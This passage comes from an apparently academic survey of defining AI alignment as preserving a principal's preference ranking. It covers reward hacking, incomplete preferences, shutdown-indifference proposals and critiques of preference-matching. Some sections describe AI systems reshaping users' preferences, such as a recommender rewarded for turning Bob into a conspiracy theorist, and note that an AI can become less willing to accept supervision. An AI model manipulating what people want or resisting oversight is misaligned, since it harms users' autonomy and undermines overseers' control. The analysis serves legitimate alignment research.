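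Later work builds on their definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a method for correcting proxies rules out hacking in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst proxy that a given correlation allows, and reports better worst-case rewards in five environments.

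These definitions are more useful for deciding whether to train on a proxy, but they no longer describe shared preferences because they compare only two policies, the base policy and the one that is best by the proxy. An AI could reverse most of the principal's preferences and still meet these definitions, as long as its final policy was no worse than the base policy. A principal who wanted to rely on the AI's judgment about other policies would need something closer to the original condition.

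### Rankings that no reward function can express

The results above assume that the principal's ranking of policies comes from a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some rankings can't come from a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Suppose a principal wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, and doesn't mind which. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others, because the reward for a step can't depend on the direction of the previous one.

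A small environment from Skalse and colleagues shows the difficulty in numbers. A robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next, with γ = 0.5. It has four deterministic policies: always go to the first room, always go to the second, stay put, and switch rooms at every step. Working out the visit counts gives

½J(first) + ½J(second) = ¾J(stay) + ¼J(switch)

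for every Markov reward. Now suppose the principal wants to know where to find the robot, so she prefers each of the first two policies to both of the others. The left side would then have to be larger than the right side, which is impossible. Skalse and colleagues found that Markov rewards can express only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply that goals should rank histories (complete records of what happened), and that preferences between policies should follow from that ranking. They add a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. A principal's preferences over gambles on histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward can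 represent them. The reward's discount may vary from step to step.

Abel and colleagues also describe a principal who prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the AI never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude her preference because both policies lead to the same histories. The robot on the grid has a different problem, which developers can fix by including its last direction in the state. The principal who wants to know the robot's location violates independence. She likes the two fixed rooms equally but dislikes a coin toss between them because it makes the robot hard to find.

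The dispute over whether such a principal is mistaken is the same as the one over Allais's gambles. Her wish seems reasonable, and so do some constrained goals, such as making as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

Other ways of stating goals can express more than a single Markov reward function. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several reward functions used together can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that temporal logic, which states goals as conditions on what happens over time, can express some rankings that Markov rewards cannot. But temporal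 logic also misses some rankings that Markov rewards can express. In an environment without chance, it can only sort deterministic policies into those that meet the condition and those that don't, so it can't rank three of them in order.

A developer can check in advance whether a Markov reward can capture the principal's preferences. Since a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, each preference becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

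If no Markov reward expresses the principal's ranking, Theorems 1 and 2 no longer apply, and this can make her position better or worse. If she only cares whether a policy's value reaches some threshold, an AI that maximizes that value shares all her strict preferences, although it also makes distinctions that she does not. But if she wants to know where to find the robot, the equation for the four policies implies that an AI with a Markov reward can avoid reversing any of her preferences only by being indifferent among all four.

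## Leaving the principal's gaps open

An AI that maximizes a reward function treats every pair of policies as comparable, including pairs that the principal can't compare. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that such an AI doesn't share her preferences, because it ranks policies that she doesn't. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases this position on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for an AI to use when it puts these values on a single scale.

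### Telling a gap from a tie

The small-improvement argument tests whether someone with no preference between two options has a tie or a gap. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa and notes that Joseph Raz later used it. Her example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer (L) and one as a philosopher (P). Suppose a principal has no preference between them, but prefers the lawyer's career with an extra $1,000 in salary (L+) to L. If L and P were tied, the principal would also have to prefer L+ to P. So if the principal still has no preference between L+ and P, then L and P were not tied.

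One objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, without her knowing it. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastier. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. This person knows everything relevant and is the authority on what tastes better to them. People have less authority over which career is better, so the objection still has some force there. This matters for an AI because if the principal's gap is only ignorance, there is a right way to fill it, and an AI that knows more about the two careers might find it.

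The argument also assumes that indifference is transitive, which is false of Luce's coffee drinker, who notices only differences of more than half a cube of sugar. She is indifferent between cups 60 and 100 and prefers cup 49 to 100, but she doesn't prefer 49 to 60. The test would indicate a gap, although she has a complete ranking underneath. Improving both options gives a better test. In Luce's model, if someone prefers an improved version of each option to the original, she must also prefer at least one improved version to the other original. A principal who prefers L+ to L and P+ to P, but prefers neither L+ to P nor P+ to L, can't fit that model, whatever her threshold.

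Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them besides better, worse and equally good, so she does not conclude that the careers are incomparable. She also thinks a choice between options on a par might be justified, while a choice between incomparable ones could not be. A preference relation has a gap in both cases, so if Chang is right, an AI could copy every gap and still miss a distinction that matters to the principal.

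### What the four conditions allow

With and without the raise, the two careers make four options. The principal prefers L+ to L and P+ to P, and she ranks no other pair. An AI can share both preferences and still put the options in any of six strict orders:

- L+ ≻ L ≻ P+ ≻ P
- L+ ≻ P+ ≻ L ≻ P
- L+ ≻ P+ ≻ P ≻ L
- P+ ≻ L+ ≻ L ≻ P
- P+ ≻ L+ ≻ P ≻ L
- P+ ≻ P ≻ L+ ≻ L

Allowing the AI to have ties adds seven complete rankings, for a total of thirteen. All thirteen satisfy both weak and strict preservation. When the principal had ranked every journey, these two conditions together allowed only one ranking. A developer who asks for both has therefore not specified whether the AI should favor the law or philosophy. An order embedding excludes all thirteen, because it requires the AI to leave the other four pairs unranked.

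Completions like these exist for a wide range of preferences. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order, meaning a preorder with no ties between different options, extends to a ranking without gaps or ties. Preferences that are not transitive can also have a complete extension, exactly when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, a condition cited in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023). The stamp collector's preferences contain such a cycle, so they have no complete extension.

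An AI can't stay neutral by turning every gap into a tie. If it ties L+ with P and P with L, it must also tie L+ with L, so it no longer shares her preference for the raise. At most two of the four gaps can become ties, as in L+ ~ P+ ≻ L ~ P. An AI with this ranking would prefer either career with the $1,000 raise to the other career without it.

The best argument for letting the AI fill gaps is that no single choice it makes can go against her preferences. Under strict preservation, the AI's favorite option on a menu is undominated, meaning that she strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it. But the AI's ranking can affect more than its pick. An AI that favors law might spend her money to secure the legal career, and one that favors philosophy might spend it to secure the philosophy career. She may have no preference against either. An AI that kept the gap would have no reason to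 spend anything, and it would have a reason to ask her.

### Several utility functions in place of one

A single utility function can't represent a gap in the principal's preferences, but it can preserve the principal's strict preferences. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that, with finitely many outcomes and a weak form of continuity, there is a utility function that gives one gamble a higher expected value than another whenever the agent strictly prefers the first. A higher expected value doesn't imply that the agent prefers that gamble, because the agent may have no preference between the two. An AI that maximizes such a function satisfies strict preservation but fills every gap.

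Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) used a set of utility functions to record the gaps too. If an agent's preferences over gambles form a preorder that satisfies independence and a stronger continuity condition, then

p ≽ q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in the set.

For example, suppose a principal prefers the coach to a waiting list for the direct train if the chance of a seat on the train is 60% or less, and prefers the waiting list if the chance is 90% or more. In between, she has no preference. If the direct train is worth 1 and no trip is worth 0, her set contains a utility function for each value of the coach from 0.6 to 0.9. She has a gap at a 75% chance of a seat and still has one at 76%, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument.

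When the principal ranked all gambles, strict preservation required an AI that maximizes expected utility to value the coach exactly as she did when both used the same scale. Now that her ranking has gaps, the AI may use any value strictly between 0.6 and 0.9. A value of exactly 0.6 or 0.9 would turn some of her strict preferences into ties, and a value outside the range would reverse some. The width of this range measures how much the definition leaves undecided.

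Özgür Evren and Efe Ok (2011) studied multi-utilities for options of any kind and asked when all the functions can be continuous. For the careers, two functions are enough. One gives L+, L, P+ and P the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both functions give each career a higher value with the raise than without it, but they order every other pair of options in opposite ways.

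Using the principal's separate objectives as the functions can create gaps that she doesn't have. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers an AI that lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list, because eating the cake does better on the objective of having cake. Everyone prefers preventing the Holocaust, so an AI that left the pair unranked would violate strict preservation. The list also doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. It would include both a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't compare them. The usual alternative, a weighted sum of the objectives, leaves no gaps.

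*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) instead gives each option an upper and a lower utility, and applies the model to data from Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. Such ranges suit the coach, but they can't represent every pattern of gaps. If one option is preferred to another exactly when its lower utility exceeds the other's upper utility, then L+ ≻ L and P+ ≻ P imply L+ ≻ P or P+ ≻ L, as in Luce's model, but the principal has neither of those last two preferences.

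Gaps can also come from beliefs. Someone who can't say how likely rain is may be unable to compare a picnic with a museum, even if she knows how much she would enjoy each in any weather. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from axioms that cover beliefs as well as utilities, and again obtains a set of expected utilities. He needs a stronger axiom to describe every member of the set as a probability function paired with a utility function.

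### Gaps that conflicting principles require

Eckersley argues that AIs making high-stakes decisions should not have complete rankings, because people hold principles that no complete ranking can satisfy. His examples come from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. One principle is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that this and several other plausible principles together imply a cycle, in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Eckersley would rather leave some populations unranked than give up one of the principles.

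He proves that one gap is never enough to break such a cycle. Suppose an AI keeps the stamp collector's preferences for A over B and for B over C, and tries to leave A and C unranked. Transitivity then requires it to prefer A to C, so that pair can't stay unranked. The AI must therefore leave at least two of the three pairs unranked.

Eckersley's other proposal is to give each possible ranking a probability. In any complete ranking, at least one step of a cycle with n steps must fail. The steps' probabilities of failure therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/n. For the three stamps, an AI can reach this limit by giving probability one third to each of A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Each of the collector's preferences then holds with probability two thirds.

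Probabilities give the AI more information than gaps do. It could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for help. But if it assigns a utility function to each ranking and averages the functions, it gets a complete ranking again.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only people or systems that threatened a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either conjecture, so the case for leaving gaps rests on the conflict between principles.

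### When people have to answer anyway

Forced-choice labels hide gaps as well as ties. Suppose a principal picks at random between L and P, and between L+ and P, but always picks L+ over L. A Bradley–Terry model fits the two even splits only if all three options have the same score, but equal scores would also predict an even split between L+ and L.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person with incomplete preferences looks irrational to an AI that assumes her preferences are complete, because she may reverse her choice when asked again. This could make the AI less willing to accept supervision. In the paper's model, an AI always defers to a fully rational person, but it defers to someone who is not fully rational only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants.

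Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, trace this kind of indecision to conflict between a person's own priorities. For each pair of options, their model adds up the weighted evidence for the first option, s₁, and for the second, s₂. The person is indifferent if the total s₁ + s₂ is too small, as she would be when deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. She is conflicted if the total is large enough but the difference between s₁ and s₂ is less than a certain fraction of it, as she would be when deciding between her mother and a thousand strangers. If that fraction is 0.25, she is conflicted when the scores are 0.40 and 0.30, and she remains conflicted if the first rises to 0.42.

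People do seem to feel such conflicts. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which each participant made three choices about who should receive a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

They then simulated people with five priorities and a learner that treated every forced answer as a real preference. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The learner's estimates of their priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%.

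Letting simulated people say that they were undecided greatly reduced the learner's error. At moderate levels of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for a learner that forced answers and modeled them perfectly, and 0.34 for one that threw undecided answers away. Having people report conflict and indifference separately made almost no difference. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real people might claim to be undecided to save effort. The learner also ended up with one weight for each priority, which is enough to rank every option. The experiment is therefore a good reason to ask people about gaps in their preferences, but it doesn't show that an AI should leave those gaps open.

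Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four language models notice when stated preferences leave a pair of items unranked. In one test, they gave each model 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked whether one item was preferred to another. The ranking of some pairs followed from a chain of comparisons of length nine, while other pairs had no chain between them. The table shows how often each model was right.

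| Model | Chain exists, open question | No chain, open question | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 100% |

The two models that did best on incomparable pairs also missed most of the chains, so their success was partly due to giving up early. Claude usually invented a preference between incomparable items by comparing how many other items each one beat or lost to. When multiple-choice questions offered "not enough information" as an answer, every model recognized the incomparable pairs. But Claude also began to choose that answer for pairs connected by a chain, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%.

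In another test, the models received a person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles the person preferred, when neither bundle was better item by item. Each model chose the bundle with the best single item in at least 80% of its answers, usually without stating that this was an assumption. In a variant, the models did so even when the other bundle had more than 20 items. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates may be out of date. The tests also concern missing information, since the person may well have a preference between the bundles, and the models' mistake was to guess it without asking.

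An AI's own choices may not come from a single ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that no single utility function with random noise could explain the intransitive choices of seven open-weight language models, and that a statistical model with several orderings predicted their choices better. Two AIs can also agree in aggregate while their separate orderings disagree, which complicates any comparison with a principal.

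### Whether gaps make an AI exploitable

Suppose an AI that keeps the principal's gaps holds an offer of L+ for her. It may trade L+ for P, because it ranks neither above the other, and then, for the same reason, trade P for L. She ends up with the legal career without the raise. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences always allow some loss of this kind. Wentworth had earlier thought otherwise, using the example of an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, so it refuses every trade and loses nothing.

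The AI's preferences permit the two trades but don't require them. Petersen proposes a rule that prevents it from making both. The AI considers whole plans and may follow any acceptable one, unless it strictly prefers a plan that was available earlier. After trading L+ for P, the AI would refuse to trade P for L, because it could have kept L+. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

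The rule may still fill the gaps in practice, because an AI that holds P and refuses L behaves as if it preferred P. Petersen replies that the AI's preferences haven't changed, since it was free to choose either L+ or P at the start. Options that the AI did not foresee can force it to settle some pairs. But Petersen proves that if the options are divided into groups so that the AI can compare options within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group remains open to an arbitrary choice. In the careers example, the AI could still choose freely between L+ and P+.

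Petersen describes which plans the agent may choose. Wentworth objected that once the agent has chosen one, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AIs a gap in their preferences between being shut down and staying on, so that they have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If such an AI commits at the start to a plan in which nobody presses the button, its operators gain little from the gap.

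The exploitation argument does not show that gaps in the principal's preferences must leave the principal worse off. To avoid exploitation, the AI has to compare whole plans and remember what it gave up, but it does not have to fill any gaps. An AI that fills them gets the same protection without needing a memory, because its trades can never lead to an option it ranks below the one it started with.

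### How to act when options are incomparable

An AI that leaves a pair of options unranked must still decide what to do. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, or doing research that might settle the question. He considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing, for instance, is itself an option, and the principal may strictly prefer either career to having none.

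Choosing at random can also go against her preferences. Suppose she can't weigh money against interest, and her set contains one utility function for each. The legal career scores 10 for money and 0 for interest, philosophy scores 0 and 10, and teaching law scores 6 on both. She has no preference between any two of these careers. But a coin toss between the legal career and philosophy has an expected score of 5 on both, so she strictly prefers teaching law to the coin toss. She also prefers it to picking one of the three at random, which has an expected score of about 5.3 on both. An AI that randomizes must therefore check the gamble itself against her preferences, as well as the careers it might lead to.

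Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving the choice. Picking is fine when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems wrong in Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. People can often resolve such choices by deliberating until they form a preference, even without learning new facts. An AI could do this for itself only by changing its own objectives, and Wang thinks the trade-offs of allowing that are unclear. If the principal resolves the choice instead, she closes the gap herself and gives the AI a new preference to follow.

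Asking her every time is often impractical. A self-driving car chooses a path at every time step, and each path balances safety against comfort and progress. Sometimes she can choose a policy in advance instead. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. It recorded how many people died under each policy, how far the organs traveled and how unequal access was between regions. The researchers could rule out policies that were worse than another on every measure, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Comparing those policies is hard, but policymakers don't have to repeat the comparison for every patient, because the policy they choose ranks the candidates for each liver automatically.

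## The view that matching a ranking is the wrong target

All four conditions are tests of how well the AI's ranking fits the principal's. Some critics reject the principal's ranking as a target, whether it covers outcomes, gambles or policies, and whether or not it has gaps. Their reasons differ, so a reply that answers one critic may not answer another.

### Preferences as products of values and reasons

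Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and attribute four theses to it:

- People's behavior approximately maximizes the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and researchers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
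- An AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

Order preservation needs only a version of the third thesis. Worley's Statement 2, for example, doesn't use utility functions and allows for gaps and cycles, so it avoids most of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to the first two. Their deeper objection is that preference is a "thin" concept, which records that one option is better than another but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty and beauty.

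Suppose two travelers both rank their options direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip. One is in a hurry, and the other finds it painful to walk between platforms or to the coach station. The railway then adds a slow overnight train with no changes, which only the second traveler would welcome. An AI that has copied the original ranking satisfies every condition for both travelers, yet it has no basis for ranking the new train.

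Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can in that context, and then chooses. A ranking of the options appears only at the second stage, and it may not cover every pair of options.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that, instead of matching a person's preference ranking, an AI should meet standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or pretend to know which option is right when a choice is hard. It can put her values ahead of a passing request, leaves her free to change them, and may refuse to help her harm someone else. It still has to learn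 her preferences, but the standard determines how it uses them. Developers already train AI this way to some extent, because annotators who compare two responses usually judge which one follows the instructions better, not which one they would want for themselves.

It is hard to say how much of the field is preferentist. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most left values undefined and used preferences as a stand-in. But their sample came only from papers citing four well-known works on training AI with human judgments, so the finding probably overstates the field's reliance on preferences.

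Defenders of order preservation can accept much of this criticism. A standard of good assistance also ranks responses, and the annotators' comparisons are evidence of that ranking, so we can ask whether the AI preserves it. But that ranking is not the principal's. If the AI refuses her request because a good assistant would, it follows the standard's order and reverses hers, so it does not share her preferences, though it may be a good AI.

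Another reply keeps the principal's ranking but extends it to every option that could come up, including the overnight train. The two travelers would then have different rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of comparisons between complete histories of the world would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. An AI would also struggle to learn it from behavior. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits the purchases perfectly. To find a more sensible explanation, the AI needs some idea of the shopper's reasons.

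### Changing the principal instead of the AI

Each condition compares two rankings, and changing either one can satisfy it. Suppose an AI prefers the coach to the train and its principal prefers the train. The AI can remove this disagreement by changing its own ranking or by persuading the principal to prefer the coach.

The AI doesn't even need to win her over. If it leaves her indifferent among all the journeys, she has no strict preferences for it to violate, so strict preservation holds whatever the AI prefers. In the reverse case, an indifferent AI satisfies Worley's formula. If the AI leaves her too confused to compare any two journeys, weak preservation holds as well.

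Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, since urges, goals, commitments and values can pull in different directions. Preferences also change over time, and people form them partly through interaction, including with AI. They argue that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that gets people's agreement by reshaping what they want counts as aligned, just as one that respects them does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a gradual form of this "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in the user's preferences.

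The evidence that AI can change what people want on a large scale is still indirect. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw changed the emotions they expressed, but this doesn't show that their preferences changed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points to clinical reports of delusions associated with long conversations with language models, and concedes that researchers still understand little about how AI agents reshape preferences.

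Training can reward an AI for trying to change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function changes over time. In one example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob's current preferences determine the system's reward at each step. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100 and converts him, and each later one gives 100. The total becomes positive with the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

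A defender can respond by fixing Bob's ranking before the AI can affect it, and by having it cover whole histories, including what happens to his own preferences. Bob ranks a history in which the AI leaves his preferences alone above one in which it changes them. An AI that ranks the two the other way does not preserve his order, even if he is pleased with the change afterwards.

But the converted Bob also ranks whole histories, and he prefers the one in which he believes the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a person's state of mind to the description of the world does not settle which of his selves should do the ranking. If the AI first meets Bob after his conversion and always uses the ranking he had when they met, it will keep him converted, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

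Following a person's initial ranking can also lead the AI to make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI that followed his first ranking would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences count, and find a drawback in each:

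| Whose judgment counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before the AI changed her |
| The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, or leave her unhappy as it does Derek |
| The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping her improve on that development |
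| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves that development unchanged | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of her that someone picks as correct | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every version of her, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

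For Bob, the last rule permits nothing but inaction, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory.

Kanwal and Tran would rather limit the AI's influence on a person's preferences. In their proposal, the AI pursues its best estimate of her well-being under five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, and it should produce results that she endorses afterwards. It should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone, or add to her factual errors. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

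If the only requirement were that the principal endorse the result, the system could convert Bob, since the converted Bob is happy with what happened. So most of the protection against manipulation comes from the limit on how far preferences may move. That limit needs a baseline, such as how the principal's preferences would have developed without the AI, but a baseline of no intervention works badly for an addict. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. A defender of fixed rankings faces much the same decision when choosing which version of Bob the AI should obey.

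### Copying mistakes and inconsistencies

A person's answers sometimes change although her values have not. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

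Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied at random. An AI should presumably follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but the choices alone often don't show which is which.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues against training AI before release to match observed human behavior. People often accept transitivity as a principle but violate it in practice, especially when there are many options, because they lose track of their earlier choices. An AI that copies their choices also copies these violations. Rodemann and colleagues would instead train AI on explicit axioms that people endorse.

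An AI with a complete ranking can't copy a cycle like the stamp collector's, but neither weak nor strict preservation gives it a useful way to rank her stamps.

The remedy that Rodemann and colleagues recommend also has a weakness. After each answer, the procedure infers everything that follows by transitivity and skips any pair that earlier answers have settled. Suppose the collector prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she first answers that she prefers A to B and B to C, the procedure records A ≻ B ≻ C and skips the question about C and A. If she first answers that she prefers B to C and C to A, it records B ≻ C ≻ A and skips the question about A and B. Both rankings are transitive, but the order of the questions determines which of her preferences the AI overrules.

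Rodemann and colleagues also report an experiment comparing two ways of generating text with GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One scored better on a statistical measure of similarity to human writing, and the other on a rule-based measure of coherence and variety. Between 57% and 73% of human judges, depending on the dataset, found the second method's text more coherent, and about 61% found it more fluent. This is evidence against imitating what people write, but hardly evidence against matching their preferences, because the experiment relies on people's preferences to decide which text is better.

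Their example of Go makes the same distinction clearer. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was stronger than a version of AlphaGo trained on human play. An AI can share human players' preference for winning without copying their moves, which would also mean copying their errors.

A preference can be transitive and still be mistaken. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth. An AI that shares their ranking will flatter them. Defenders of the definition usually reply that the AI should match idealized preferences, those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, similarly appeals to what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter.

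Idealization works well when the person only lacks a fact, such as the closure of the direct train line. In other cases, developers must use behavior that includes the person's mistakes to infer preferences that nobody can observe. A traveler who always takes the direct train may like it best, or may like it least and always choose badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that favoring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out the second possibility. They suggest assuming that people reason sensibly within limits of time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they thought about for longer.

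Idealization also does not help with changes that involve no new facts or better reasoning, such as Derek's new dislike of poetry, because someone would have to decide which Derek is the ideal one. An AI that follows idealized preferences will sometimes overrule what the principal says she wants, and she may be unable to tell whether it understands her better than she understands herself or has misunderstood her.

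### Trying to do what the principal wants

Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its principal if it is trying to do what she wants, which does not require them to share preferences. Suppose an AI buys its principal apples because it wrongly believes she prefers them to oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted, even though its ranking of the two fruits is the reverse of hers.

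An AI can also share her ranking without trying to help her. Suppose the AI wants her to have apples, and she happens to like apples too. The AI satisfies every condition for now, but if she comes to prefer oranges, it will keep buying apples because its ranking never depended on hers.

A defender can capture this dependence by changing what the AI ranks. Each option would combine a fruit with a taste the principal might have, so apples for someone who likes apples and apples for someone who likes oranges would be different options. An AI trying to serve her ranks the fruit she likes above the other for each taste she might have. The AI that bought apples by mistake has this ranking but a false belief about her taste. The AI that simply likes her to have apples does not have this ranking, because it prefers apples even for someone who likes oranges.

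The revised condition still preserves order, but only within each taste. It doesn't specify how the AI should compare options across tastes, which matters if the AI can influence what she likes. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 1 to giving her the fruit she likes and 0 to giving her the other. The shop always has apples but is out of oranges half the time. The AI's expected utility is then 1 if she likes apples but only 0.5 if she likes oranges, so it gains by making her like apples. Adding 0.5 to both utilities when she likes oranges would remove this incentive without changing the order within either taste.

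Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general problem that an AI whose reward depends on the user's instructions may manipulate the user into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy. They suggest treating outcomes under different instructions as incomparable, much as Thornley proposed for shutdown, but say it is still unclear how to build such an AI at scale.

The intent definition has these difficulties too. Christiano called it extremely imprecise, partly because it does not specify what H wants or what it means for an AI to try. Rankings within each taste are one way to make "what H wants" exact. But observing a limited set of the AI's choices may not be enough to establish what it is trying to do.

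### The same goals with different information

An AI can share the principal's goals exactly and still act against her wishes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) draws on economists' models of delegation, in which a principal asks an agent to act on her behalf. In these models, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem between the two. If they have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes the agent serve her even when their goals differ. If their information differs, an agent whose incentives match hers may still do something she doesn't want.

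LaCroix describes three kinds of information gap. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent does, to assess its abilities before she delegates to it, or to prove to a third party what it did. All three have counterparts in AI, where people often can't follow a model's internal workings or check its output. LaCroix adds that conflicting objectives can cause problems in AI even without an information gap, because developers cannot specify an objective completely.

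Suppose the principal has sprained her ankle and the AI doesn't know. Both prefer journeys that don't hurt her, but the AI books a journey with a change of trains, so she has to limp between platforms. If the AI had known about her ankle, it would have agreed with her choice, whereas in the example of the closed train line she would have come to agree with the AI's.

A defender can reply that shared preferences are necessary for alignment but not sufficient. The AI that booked the wrong train had the right preferences but didn't know about her ankle, so the remedy is to tell it. If the AI had wanted to hurt her, telling it would have made matters worse. Separating preferences from information therefore helps identify what went wrong, but it also means that an AI can fully satisfy the definition and still behave badly.

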